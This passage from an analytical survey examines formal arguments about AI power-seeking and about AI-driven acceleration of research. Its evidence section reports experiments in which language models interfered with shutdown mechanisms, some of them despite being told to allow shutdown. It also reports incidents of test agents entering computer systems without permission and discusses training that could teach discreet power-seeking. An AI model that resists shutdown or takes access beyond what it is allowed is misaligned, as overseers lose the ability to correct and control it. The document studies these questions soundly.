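The models so far assume that the AI has particular goals. A more ambitious argument is meant to work without that assumption. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some things, such as survival and resources, help with so many different goals that most intelligent agents would pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

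Theorists describe a world as a set of states, with rules for how an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. The theorists don't know the reward function, so they ask which actions would be best under most possible reward functions.

In a simple example, an agent can either let people shut it down or stay on. If it shuts down, it remains in that state forever. If it stays on, it can settle in any of three other states, such as tidying a house, trading shares or writing poetry. The agent is patient and cares only about where it ends up. If we draw the reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. There is therefore a three in four chance that reaching the best state requires staying on.

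The theorem does not need random draws. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on another state in the other 18. The same count holds for any four different numbers, so three times as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average reward it could get from that state across the goals it might have. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can reach any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. By this definition, an agent usually keeps more power by staying on.

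The result also applies to much larger worlds, such as the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state and can do nothing more, while a living player can reach thousands of outcomes. If we keep the rules of movement but replace the scoring with arbitrary rewards, most reward functions still favour avoiding immediate death. This holds even if the agent has no fear of death or human instinct for power.

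However, the result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If each choice leads first to a waiting room with its own random reward, and the agent cares only about its next reward, it is equally likely to pick either room, however many options lie beyond. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts perfectly in a finite world it fully observes, which no real system does, though the researchers expect the main conclusions to generalise.

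In discussing what the theorem means, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. They say they have not proved this and do not yet understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from others. In the example above, for instance, the agent harms nobody by staying on to write poetry.

### Whether trained goals resemble a random draw

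The count of 18 out of 24 becomes a probability only if each rearrangement is equally likely, but engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Suppose they give shutdown a reward of 0.9, and the other three rewards are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then the best outcome about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which nearly reverses the original odds. The theorem remains true, because most rearrangements of these rewards still favour staying on, but there is no longer any reason to expect those rearrangements.

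In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection with a different example. He imagines a passer-by who gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the passer-by only narrowly avoided becoming one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before, because his values came from his upbringing and not from shuffling numbers.

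Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the world. We could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, each a different way of counting sheep, there are twelve final states in all. The best one is then in Dreamland nine times in twelve, so the argument that predicted resistance to shutdown now predicts that three agents in four will go to Dreamland.

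A defender can say that a sensible agent would see that all nine states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because the conclusion then depends on what the agent thinks the states have in common rather than on how many there are.

His other main complaint is that the conclusion is too weak to support fears of catastrophe. The theorem shows at most that power would be useful to many agents, but the argument needs to show that many would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would help with most of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too.

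The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study randomly chosen desires. He found some bias towards keeping options open, but Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts this leads to conquest. Wiping people out could itself remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with. Gallow concludes that we can't show that AI would seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about what it wants and how it works.

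These objections succeed against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but three replies would still leave some reason to worry.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a plausible claim about engineering, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

Another reply is that training may favour power-seeking even though it is not random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to outcomes that trainers reward. If trainers punish only the cases they notice, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly. The paper also cites a 2023 study of text-based social games, in which language models trained to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions. This argument is better than the count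 of rearrangements because it describes a process that could produce the behaviour. It also implies that the strength of the effect depends on what trainers reward and how much they notice.

In the third reply, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may often predict little, because we can't always say which of two options gives more power. Suppose one option lets an agent reach outcomes 1 and 2, and another lets it reach outcomes 3 and 4. Which is better depends on the agent's goals. But a third option that lets it reach any of the four is at least as good as either, whatever its goals. The thesis therefore predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power than about one choosing between a larger budget and a faster computer.

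This fits the market model, in which the AI attacks only once its chance of taking everything is high enough. It also means the thesis is hardest to test in the cases where it would matter most. The argument still doesn't apply to an agent that dislikes having taken power by force, because that agent treats an outcome reached by force as different from the same outcome reached without it.

### What expected utility theory predicts

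Most of these models assume an agent that maximises something, usually expected utility. One common justification is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader can lead it from apples to pears, then to bananas and back to apples, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three cents less. On this argument, training or competition should remove such inconsistencies, leaving behaviour that looks like expected utility maximisation.

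Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own paper but is sceptical of this justification. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that there may be some pressure towards consistency but questions where it leads. An agent that tries to repair a cycle in its preferences may only move it. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

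Grace also doubts that useful AI needs to be close to a maximiser. A machine could tidy a house by following a very large number of rules for different situations. It would reliably produce tidy houses without looking for strange new ways to do so or trying to become more consistent. If maximisers are hard to control, buyers have a reason to prefer less single-minded AI, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

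A more basic difficulty is that the theory rules out very little until someone specifies what the agent cares about. An AI that always shuts down on request maximises expected utility if it gives a value of 1 to obeying and 0 to everything else, and an AI that always resists does so if those values are reversed. Without limits on what counts as an outcome, the theory's restrictiveness is close to zero. The lottery experiments described earlier could test it only because economists also assumed that people care about their winnings alone.

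In a published conversation in 2021, Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, pressed Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known people arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and he relies heavily on the idea that capable systems steer towards outcomes as expected utility theory describes. They discussed what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

Yudkowsky said that this doesn't happen much, because people had already noticed the obvious consequences. For example, the theory implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's implication that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody, although organisms could have enjoyed rolling down hills instead. He thought the Apollo programme was deeper evidence, because brains that evolved for life on the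 savanna got people to the moon.

Ngo accepted that a theory can gain support from facts people already know. But he would expect a theory that makes such strong claims about things nobody can yet check to also tell people something new about things they can check. He said that clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits old data, and that predictions made in advance are nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, so people have to reason from those as best they can. He had no detailed advance predictions to offer, and said he adjusted his confidence for that.

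Yudkowsky is right that an old fact can support a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. But rival theories also predict the behaviour in his examples. A person who follows habits, copies neighbours and settles for good enough will also look for a way around a regulation. The examples support the claim that people pursue things they want, which nobody in the debate denies, but they don't show that a capable AI would pursue one thing without limit.

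A commenter on the conversation then proposed a real advance prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, using energy to do so. If it uses its resources efficiently, we should be able to assign a value to each substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose that turning A into B, B into C and C into A each uses up energy, forming a cycle like the fruit trader's. The three reactions can't all be worthwhile, because B would have to be worth more than A, C more than B, and A more than C. The cell should therefore shut down at least one of them.

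The prediction is specific, and the commenter had seen no data on it. He said that if a cell runs such a cycle, biologists should find that the cycle does something useful that the model left out, such as letting the cell respond quickly to a change. If they look and find nothing, that would be "a very big strike" against the theory. Another commenter worried that this leaves too much room for excuses. Biologists do know of such cycles, which they call futile cycles, and some seem to produce heat or help with regulation, so the test would depend on how often they look for a purpose and find none.

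Even a clear success would have limited relevance to AI. It would show that natural selection removes waste from chemistry that cells have used for billions of years, but not how quickly training removes inconsistency from a neural network or what goals the resulting system would have.

### Evidence from current AI systems

Researchers can now study some of these questions directly in AI systems. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The more capable models chose more consistently, with fewer cycles, and a utility function described their choices better. This is some evidence that consistency grows with capability.

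However, a system that has learned from text written by fairly consistent people may answer a questionnaire fairly consistently without using those answers to plan any actions. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the values language models appear to hold can change a good deal with the format of the question. A model might therefore answer consistently within one questionnaire but not across two.

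The evidence on shutdown is more direct. In experiments published in 2025 by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, several models interfered with a mechanism that was about to switch them off before they finished a task. Some did so even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind, using a similar set-up, found that the resistance disappeared when they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task.

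Instrumental convergence predicts the first result, since a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. The second result suggests that the models examined were trying to follow conflicting instructions and had no fixed goal of staying on. Both can be true. A system that resists only when it misunderstands its orders is still a practical problem, but its resistance gives less reason to expect the same from a system that understands them.

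In 2026, AI developers also disclosed incidents in which agents under test got into computer systems they had no permission to use. These incidents happened outside staged scenarios, and gaining access in order to do well on a task is an instrumental step of the kind Bostrom described. They show that some current systems will take such steps without being asked, but not that the systems wanted access for its own sake or would pursue it without limit.

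Thorstad offers some evidence on the other side. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an absurd reading of its goal, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when nobody has pointed out the moral question. The incidents show that agents can overstep their permission in less dramatic ways.

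The evidence supports a modest version of instrumental convergence. Some AI systems gain access or avoid interruption when that helps with a task. How often they do so appears to depend on their training and instructions, as Thorstad and Gallow would expect, and not on how many options they have.

### How to test the models

The models prove less than people on either side of the debate sometimes suppose, and most of them predict nothing about real AI without further assumptions.

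| Model | What it proves | What it assumes | What it predicts about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange economy | A trader who can take everything at no cost does at least as well by taking it | Certain success, no production, no concern for others | An attack once the chance of success passes a threshold, if we know the AI's aims |
| Jones's spending model | Heavy spending is worthwhile if the risk is high enough and money reduces it | The size of the risk and the effect of spending | Nothing about whether AI is dangerous |
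| Principal-agent models | How to reward an agent whose work is hard to observe | Enforceable contracts and a limited set of actions | Little, unless the agent's options match the model's |
| Power-seeking theorem | Most rearrangements of rewards favour keeping options open | Perfect choice and, for a forecast, equally likely rearrangements | More resistance to shutdown when staying on offers more options |
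| Expected utility theory | Consistent preferences have a numerical representation | That training produces consistency | Fewer cycles in choices, but nothing about power without known aims |

The forecast people draw from the power-seeking theorem is the easiest to test. Researchers could train many agents by the same method and vary only the number of things an agent can do if it stays on. If trained goals resembled a random draw, about half the agents would avoid shutdown when there was one alternative, three-quarters when there were three, and nine-tenths when there were nine. If Thorstad is right, the share should depend mainly on what the trainers rewarded. As a further check, researchers could add a Dreamland with many idle states, since the counting argument implies that agents should go there in large numbers.

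The useful test of expected utility theory is whether values estimated from one set of choices predict what a system does in a quite different task. Researchers could estimate those values, publish a forecast, and compare it with the system's actions. They should also fit the same utility function to shuffled choices to see how much of its success comes from its flexibility. They could test a principal-agent model in a similar way by keeping supervision fixed, making the agent more capable, and measuring whether it puts the extra ability into the work or into faking results.

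Testing the market model requires an experiment in which an AI agent can trade with others or try to seize their goods. With the numbers used above, an agent that cares only about goods should switch from trading to seizing when the chance of a successful seizure passes 15%, and this threshold should rise as trade becomes more valuable. If an agent never switches, even when success is certain, that would be evidence of a real aversion to seizing. The main weakness of this experiment is that a capable agent may realise the market is simulated. It might then behave well because it thinks it is being watched, or badly because it knows nobody will get hurt. Researchers would have to rule out both explanations before applying the result to a system with real power.

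## Growth models applied to AI that does research

Economists have answered Cowen's call for formal models more fully on how fast AI might improve than on what goals it might have. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, better systems could produce still better ones faster and faster. But each improvement could also be harder to find than the last, and progress would then slow. Growth models can describe either outcome, and the evidence about which is more likely comes almost entirely from research done by people.

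### Testing near and applying far

Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, argued that new theories are far too easy to invent. He wanted people to test them on cases we know well and use only the successful ones to reason about unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who explains the great voids in distant space by a new kind of matter should first try to find or make some nearby.

Hanson wrote this during a debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody would have time to react. Hanson expected any sudden acceleration to be worldwide.

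Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before it. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. His rule of relying on tested ideas therefore protects us from untested theories, but the tested ones may not cover the new case.

In the post *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky added that past data usually support more than one theory, which is the same problem of underconstraint we saw with the lottery and the decision tree. His main example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

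Suppose computing power has doubled every 18 months. Three different explanations could produce that same curve. Computing power may double simply as time passes. Each doubling may take 18 months of thinking by a research staff of fixed size. Or each doubling may take three times as much research as the one before, and companies have tripled their research every 18 months to keep up.

Suppose the researchers are programs running on the newest chips, so they think twice as fast after each doubling in chip speed, and their number stays fixed. If progress depends only on calendar time, each doubling still takes 18 months. If each doubling requires the same amount of research, the first takes 18 months, the next 9, and the next 4.5, and the total stays below 36 months however many doublings there are. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the first takes 18 months,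 the next 27, and the next about 40.

Records of research spending show whether companies had to increase their effort. But everyone in those records thought at human speed, so the records can't directly show what faster researchers would achieve.

Yudkowsky also criticised a growth model in which people create ideas by combining old ones three at a time. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, and two hundred give about 1.3 million. Both numbers are more than people can explore, so growth in the model depends on the number of people exploring them. A good fit to past growth therefore supports only the claim that there are more possible ideas than people can explore, not the formula for counting combinations.

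Hanson answered that hundreds of economists had spent decades testing growth theory against data and rival theories, while Yudkowsky was asking people to trust his own untested ideas. Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's Law would have followed the same course if it had been possible since 1970 to run a human-equivalent researcher on a computer. Hanson pointed to one of his papers, which used one of the simplest standard growth models to study an economy with computer-based workers.

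Yudkowsky replied that the paper took Moore's Law as given and left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many assumptions an economist can add to a standard model before it stops being "vetted", and wanted a criterion that would apply to both sides.

Hanson answered that vetting is a matter of degree, as is the difference between the familiar cases and the new one, and that our confidence should depend on both. He also explained that the simplest growth models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training.

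Yudkowsky objected that having more researchers is not the same as having faster ones, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Someone with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or combine the two, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from the best single choice. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

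Hanson's criterion is sensible, and it suggests that growth theory deserves more trust about diminishing returns than about very fast researchers. It also counts against confident predictions of an explosion. In another post, Hanson imagined a company whose many models of demand for its product fall into two groups, one predicting failure and the other billions in profit. He argued that investors should still be doubtful, because very few million-dollar investments earn billions. Yudkowsky replied that most AI designs will fail too, but that companies such as Microsoft and Google do exist.

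In 2013, Yudkowsky objected that a trend observed while people did the research may change when machines do it, and he presented this as a case of the Lucas critique. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a critic's blog post, quotes his story of meeting the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's chart showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain and later exceeding it a billion times over, and Yudkowsky questioned whether the same trend should hold throughout.

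He also suggested a fairer way to argue in *New report*, the announcement of his 2013 paper. Each side would write down curves showing how much progress an investment in research yields, and say which curves past observations rule out. Economists have since done some of this.

### Workers that come out of a factory

Even well-tested ideas may contradict each other in the new case. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives an example in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a combination of chips, software and robots that can do whatever ambitious adults can do, including founding companies and doing research.

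One well-supported principle is that labour keeps its value when a population grows, because the extra workers soon find new productive things to do. Another is that goods get cheaper as factories make more of them, because of economies of scale and better methods. An artificial worker is both labour and a manufactured good, so the first principle implies that the price of its work will stay high and the second implies that it will fall.

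Suppose that a machine worker costs $20,000 to build and earns its owner $20,000 a year after running costs. If owners spend all the earnings on more machines, the number of machines doubles in a year. Suppose also that each doubling cuts the building cost by 20%, and that there is enough new work for every machine to keep earning $20,000. The next doubling then takes 0.8 years, and the one after that takes 0.64. At this rate, the number of machines would double infinitely many times within five years, which is impossible, so something would have to run out first.

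Growth could be very fast even if earnings fell. If earnings dropped by 20% with each doubling, as the building cost did, the number of machines would still double every year. If they dropped by 40%, each doubling would take a third longer than the last. The result depends on whether earnings or costs fall faster, and neither principle determines which does.

Byrnes concludes that anyone who takes both principles seriously should expect the world economy to grow by much more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third well-supported principle, that economies don't grow nearly that fast. He calls this a trilemma because the three principles can't all be true.

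One commenter objected that "high" and "low" prices may refer to different comparisons. A chip's price could be close to the value of the work it does and still be tiny relative to a much larger economy. Another pointed out that prices may be high in some markets and low in others, so an average could be misleading. These are fair points about wages and prices, but they don't resolve the conflict over growth.

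We can't infer from the past which principle would fail, because nothing has ever been both a full substitute for a worker and a product that factories can make in any number. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources, and the direction of technical change. They add that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one.

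### A small effect and an explosive one

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known model that predicts a small effect of AI on productivity. He calculates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another that automation would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Early experiments with AI tools suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu thought this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested fairly easy tasks, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53%.

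This figure clearly depends on two inputs, the share of tasks AI affects and the share of their cost it saves. If these were 20% and 30%, the gain would be 6%. The formula leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research, so it can't be used to predict whether research will accelerate, just as the tomato model can't be used to predict whether someone will breed a better tomato.

Research-feedback models leave out nearly everything else. In a simple version, AI does all of the AI research, and the number of chips never changes. Let I be the total research done so far, and let A be the level of the software, meaning how much research the chips can do in a year. Suppose that

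A = I^r

so each doubling of I gives r doublings of A. Since research proceeds at rate A, the time needed to go from I to 2I is proportional to I^(1−r). Each doubling of total research therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
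| 1.0 | as long as the last | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long as the last | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

When r is 1.2, all the doublings together take less than eight years, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good within that time. This can't happen, so the model must fail before then. For instance, training a leading AI system can take three months or more, which is about as long as the tenth doubling takes in the model. But a great deal could change before the model fails.

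When r is below 1, research never stops, but it falls further and further behind a steady rate of growth. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether this one number is above or below 1.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. In the past, people supplied that effort, and the number of researchers didn't double just because the software had improved. A value above 1 is therefore consistent with the fairly steady progress we have seen.

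In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares his estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
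| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

This is roughly what Hanson asked for, since each estimate comes from a field that researchers have already observed, but the estimates differ. Each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last under the chess estimate, but only a little over half as long under the highest estimate for language models.

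Tadepalli's figure shows how much the result depends on the data. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. His range for efficiency growth alone runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. With the same growth in staff, r could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

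Tadepalli also questions treating labour as a single quantity, which Hanson defended. If researchers differ only in how much they produce, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

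Suppose every research project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 90% of the work instantly and for free. The human staff can then spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so research becomes ten times as fast. Research can't get any faster until AI learns to do some of the remaining tasks, however efficient the software becomes. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of staff and chips only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough.

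Tadepalli can't observe the share of tasks that AI can do, so he infers it from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli combines the growth of this horizon with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests. He infers that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

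On this basis, the return for capability is 3.45, well above the required level of 1. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly replace one another. If they had to come in fixed proportions, his central figures would still give a return of about 1.35. But METR chose those 96 tasks for testing AI, and they may not represent the work of an AI company. If very long tasks are more common at AI companies than in METR's collection, people will remain a bottleneck for longer.

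Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says that this is not the probability of an explosion, and Hanson's imaginary company shows why. The share of draws would be a probability only if we had some reason to think that the ranges and the model match the world.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

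Researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training of products. If AI suddenly supplied a million good researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Suppose doubling the number of researchers makes research 1.41 times as fast, and doubling computing power does the same, so that doubling both doubles its speed. If the number of chips is fixed, better software adds only half as many doublings to the speed of research as it did in the simple model. The return to research, r, must then be above 2 for progress to accelerate. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last, compared with 0.87 times in the simple model.

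In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a company that can easily switch will use less of whichever has become more expensive. Their estimates ranged from easy substitution to almost none.

According to Chan and colleagues, the crucial question is whether useful experiments must get bigger as the largest AI systems do. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software can't cause an explosion by itself. Big experiments may be necessary because a trick that helps a small system may fail in a large one. But researchers already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this.

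The evidence doesn't settle the matter. AI companies have recently been adding both researchers and chips quickly, so we can learn little from their records about what they would do with many more researchers and no more chips. Their heavy spending on experiments shows that experiments are valuable, but not that research would stop without more of them.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and far surpasses people within about three years. The group also published the models behind its dates. One of them extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizon and allowed for the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

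In June 2025, a critic writing as titotal objected that the accelerating curve in these models had little support and largely determined the result. The arithmetic is the same as when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. A system that can do one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings, or about 34 months, to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A system that can do only one-second tasks, which are 3,600 times shorter, needs 23 doublings, or about 46 months, which is only about a year longer.

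Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended the idea of acceleration. He argued that if AI can eventually do every task that people can do, however long it takes them, its time horizon will be infinite. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so the doubling must speed up at some point.

This is a good argument that the steady trend can't last all the way to human-level AI, but neither it nor the measurements show when the trend will bend or how sharply. Tadepalli reports that METR's horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. Either a constantly accelerating curve or a single change of pace around 2023 could produce these figures, and the two would give very different dates for the same milestone.

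In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They judged that the progress they could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

The forecasters deserve credit for making predictions that they could grade, which few people on either side of this debate have done. They predicted faster progress than occurred, but a naive forecast of slow progress might well have done worse. However, these results mostly test how well they extended existing trends. In the scenario, AI begins to speed up research greatly only after 2025, so the accuracy of the predictions for that year is weak evidence about the feedback.

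### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

AI now does much of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development that Anthropic's systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This shows that AI is helping to improve AI, as computers did when engineers first used them to design better computer chips, but not that progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

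In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Multiplying the strengths of these three effects gives the strength of this loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is above 1.

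The model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, to measure capability. A 1% improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The model also assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so 1% more effort yields 1% more efficiency. If one extra point on the index makes research 15% more productive, the software becomes about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. If the productivity gain is less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

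To see how close we are to 15% per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI, whereas Anthropic's engineers recently estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required AI to make research about nine times as productive.

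Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer. But the gain from the latest few points could be much larger than the average over all 16.

The conclusion depends on the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. That figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the same 9% already exceeds. An estimate of 2.5-fold raises the threshold to about 18%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

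Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might later fall back below it. Suppose that training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also distinguish progress on narrow skills, such as making software run faster, from progress on the broader skills that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at improving its own code but improve only slowly at running a hospital.

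Revenue from AI could also strengthen a loop that is too weak by itself. More capable AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips, and more chips make AI more capable. This route is slower, because factories and power stations take time to build, but it doesn't require r to be above 1.

### Observations that would separate the models

The most useful measurement would be how quickly software efficiency is improving in the leading AI systems. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of his uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24%. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Companies could measure the rate by recording how much computing power each new system needs for the same set of research tasks.

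AI companies would also have to record their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research, the last of which has no public figures. Without such records, outsiders who see AI improving faster can't tell whether the speedup comes from feedback or from companies buying more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even rapid progress may not be self-sustaining. A clearer sign of feedback would be software efficiency improving at an increasing rate while a company's staff and chips stayed about the same.

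An experiment could settle much of the dispute over bottlenecks. A company could randomly give some teams twice as many AI researchers, some twice as much computing power for experiments, and some both. If computing power is the bottleneck, extra AI researchers alone should achieve hardly anything. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would work in each case, which would be cheaper but give weaker evidence.

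Companies could test the 15% threshold in much the same way, by giving a new AI system to some research teams while others keep the previous one. If the new system scores two points higher on the index, the teams using it should get about 30% more research done. The comparison should count finished improvements rather than lines of code, since AI can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

Economists can test Acemoglu's model with data from ordinary businesses by measuring what share of tasks companies have handed to AI and how much they have saved, then repeating his multiplication with current figures. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in the next three years, about twice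 what Acemoglu predicted for the whole economy over ten. If those gains don't appear, his small estimate will look better, but we will still learn little from it about research inside AI companies.

The relevant figures for Byrnes's trilemma are the cost of building and running an AI worker and the amount that worker earns. If earnings fall faster than costs as the number of AI workers grows, then the work is running out faster than the factories are improving, and growth should slow. If costs keep falling faster than earnings, owners have reason to build more machines until they run short of something AI can't quickly supply, such as land, energy or permission to build.
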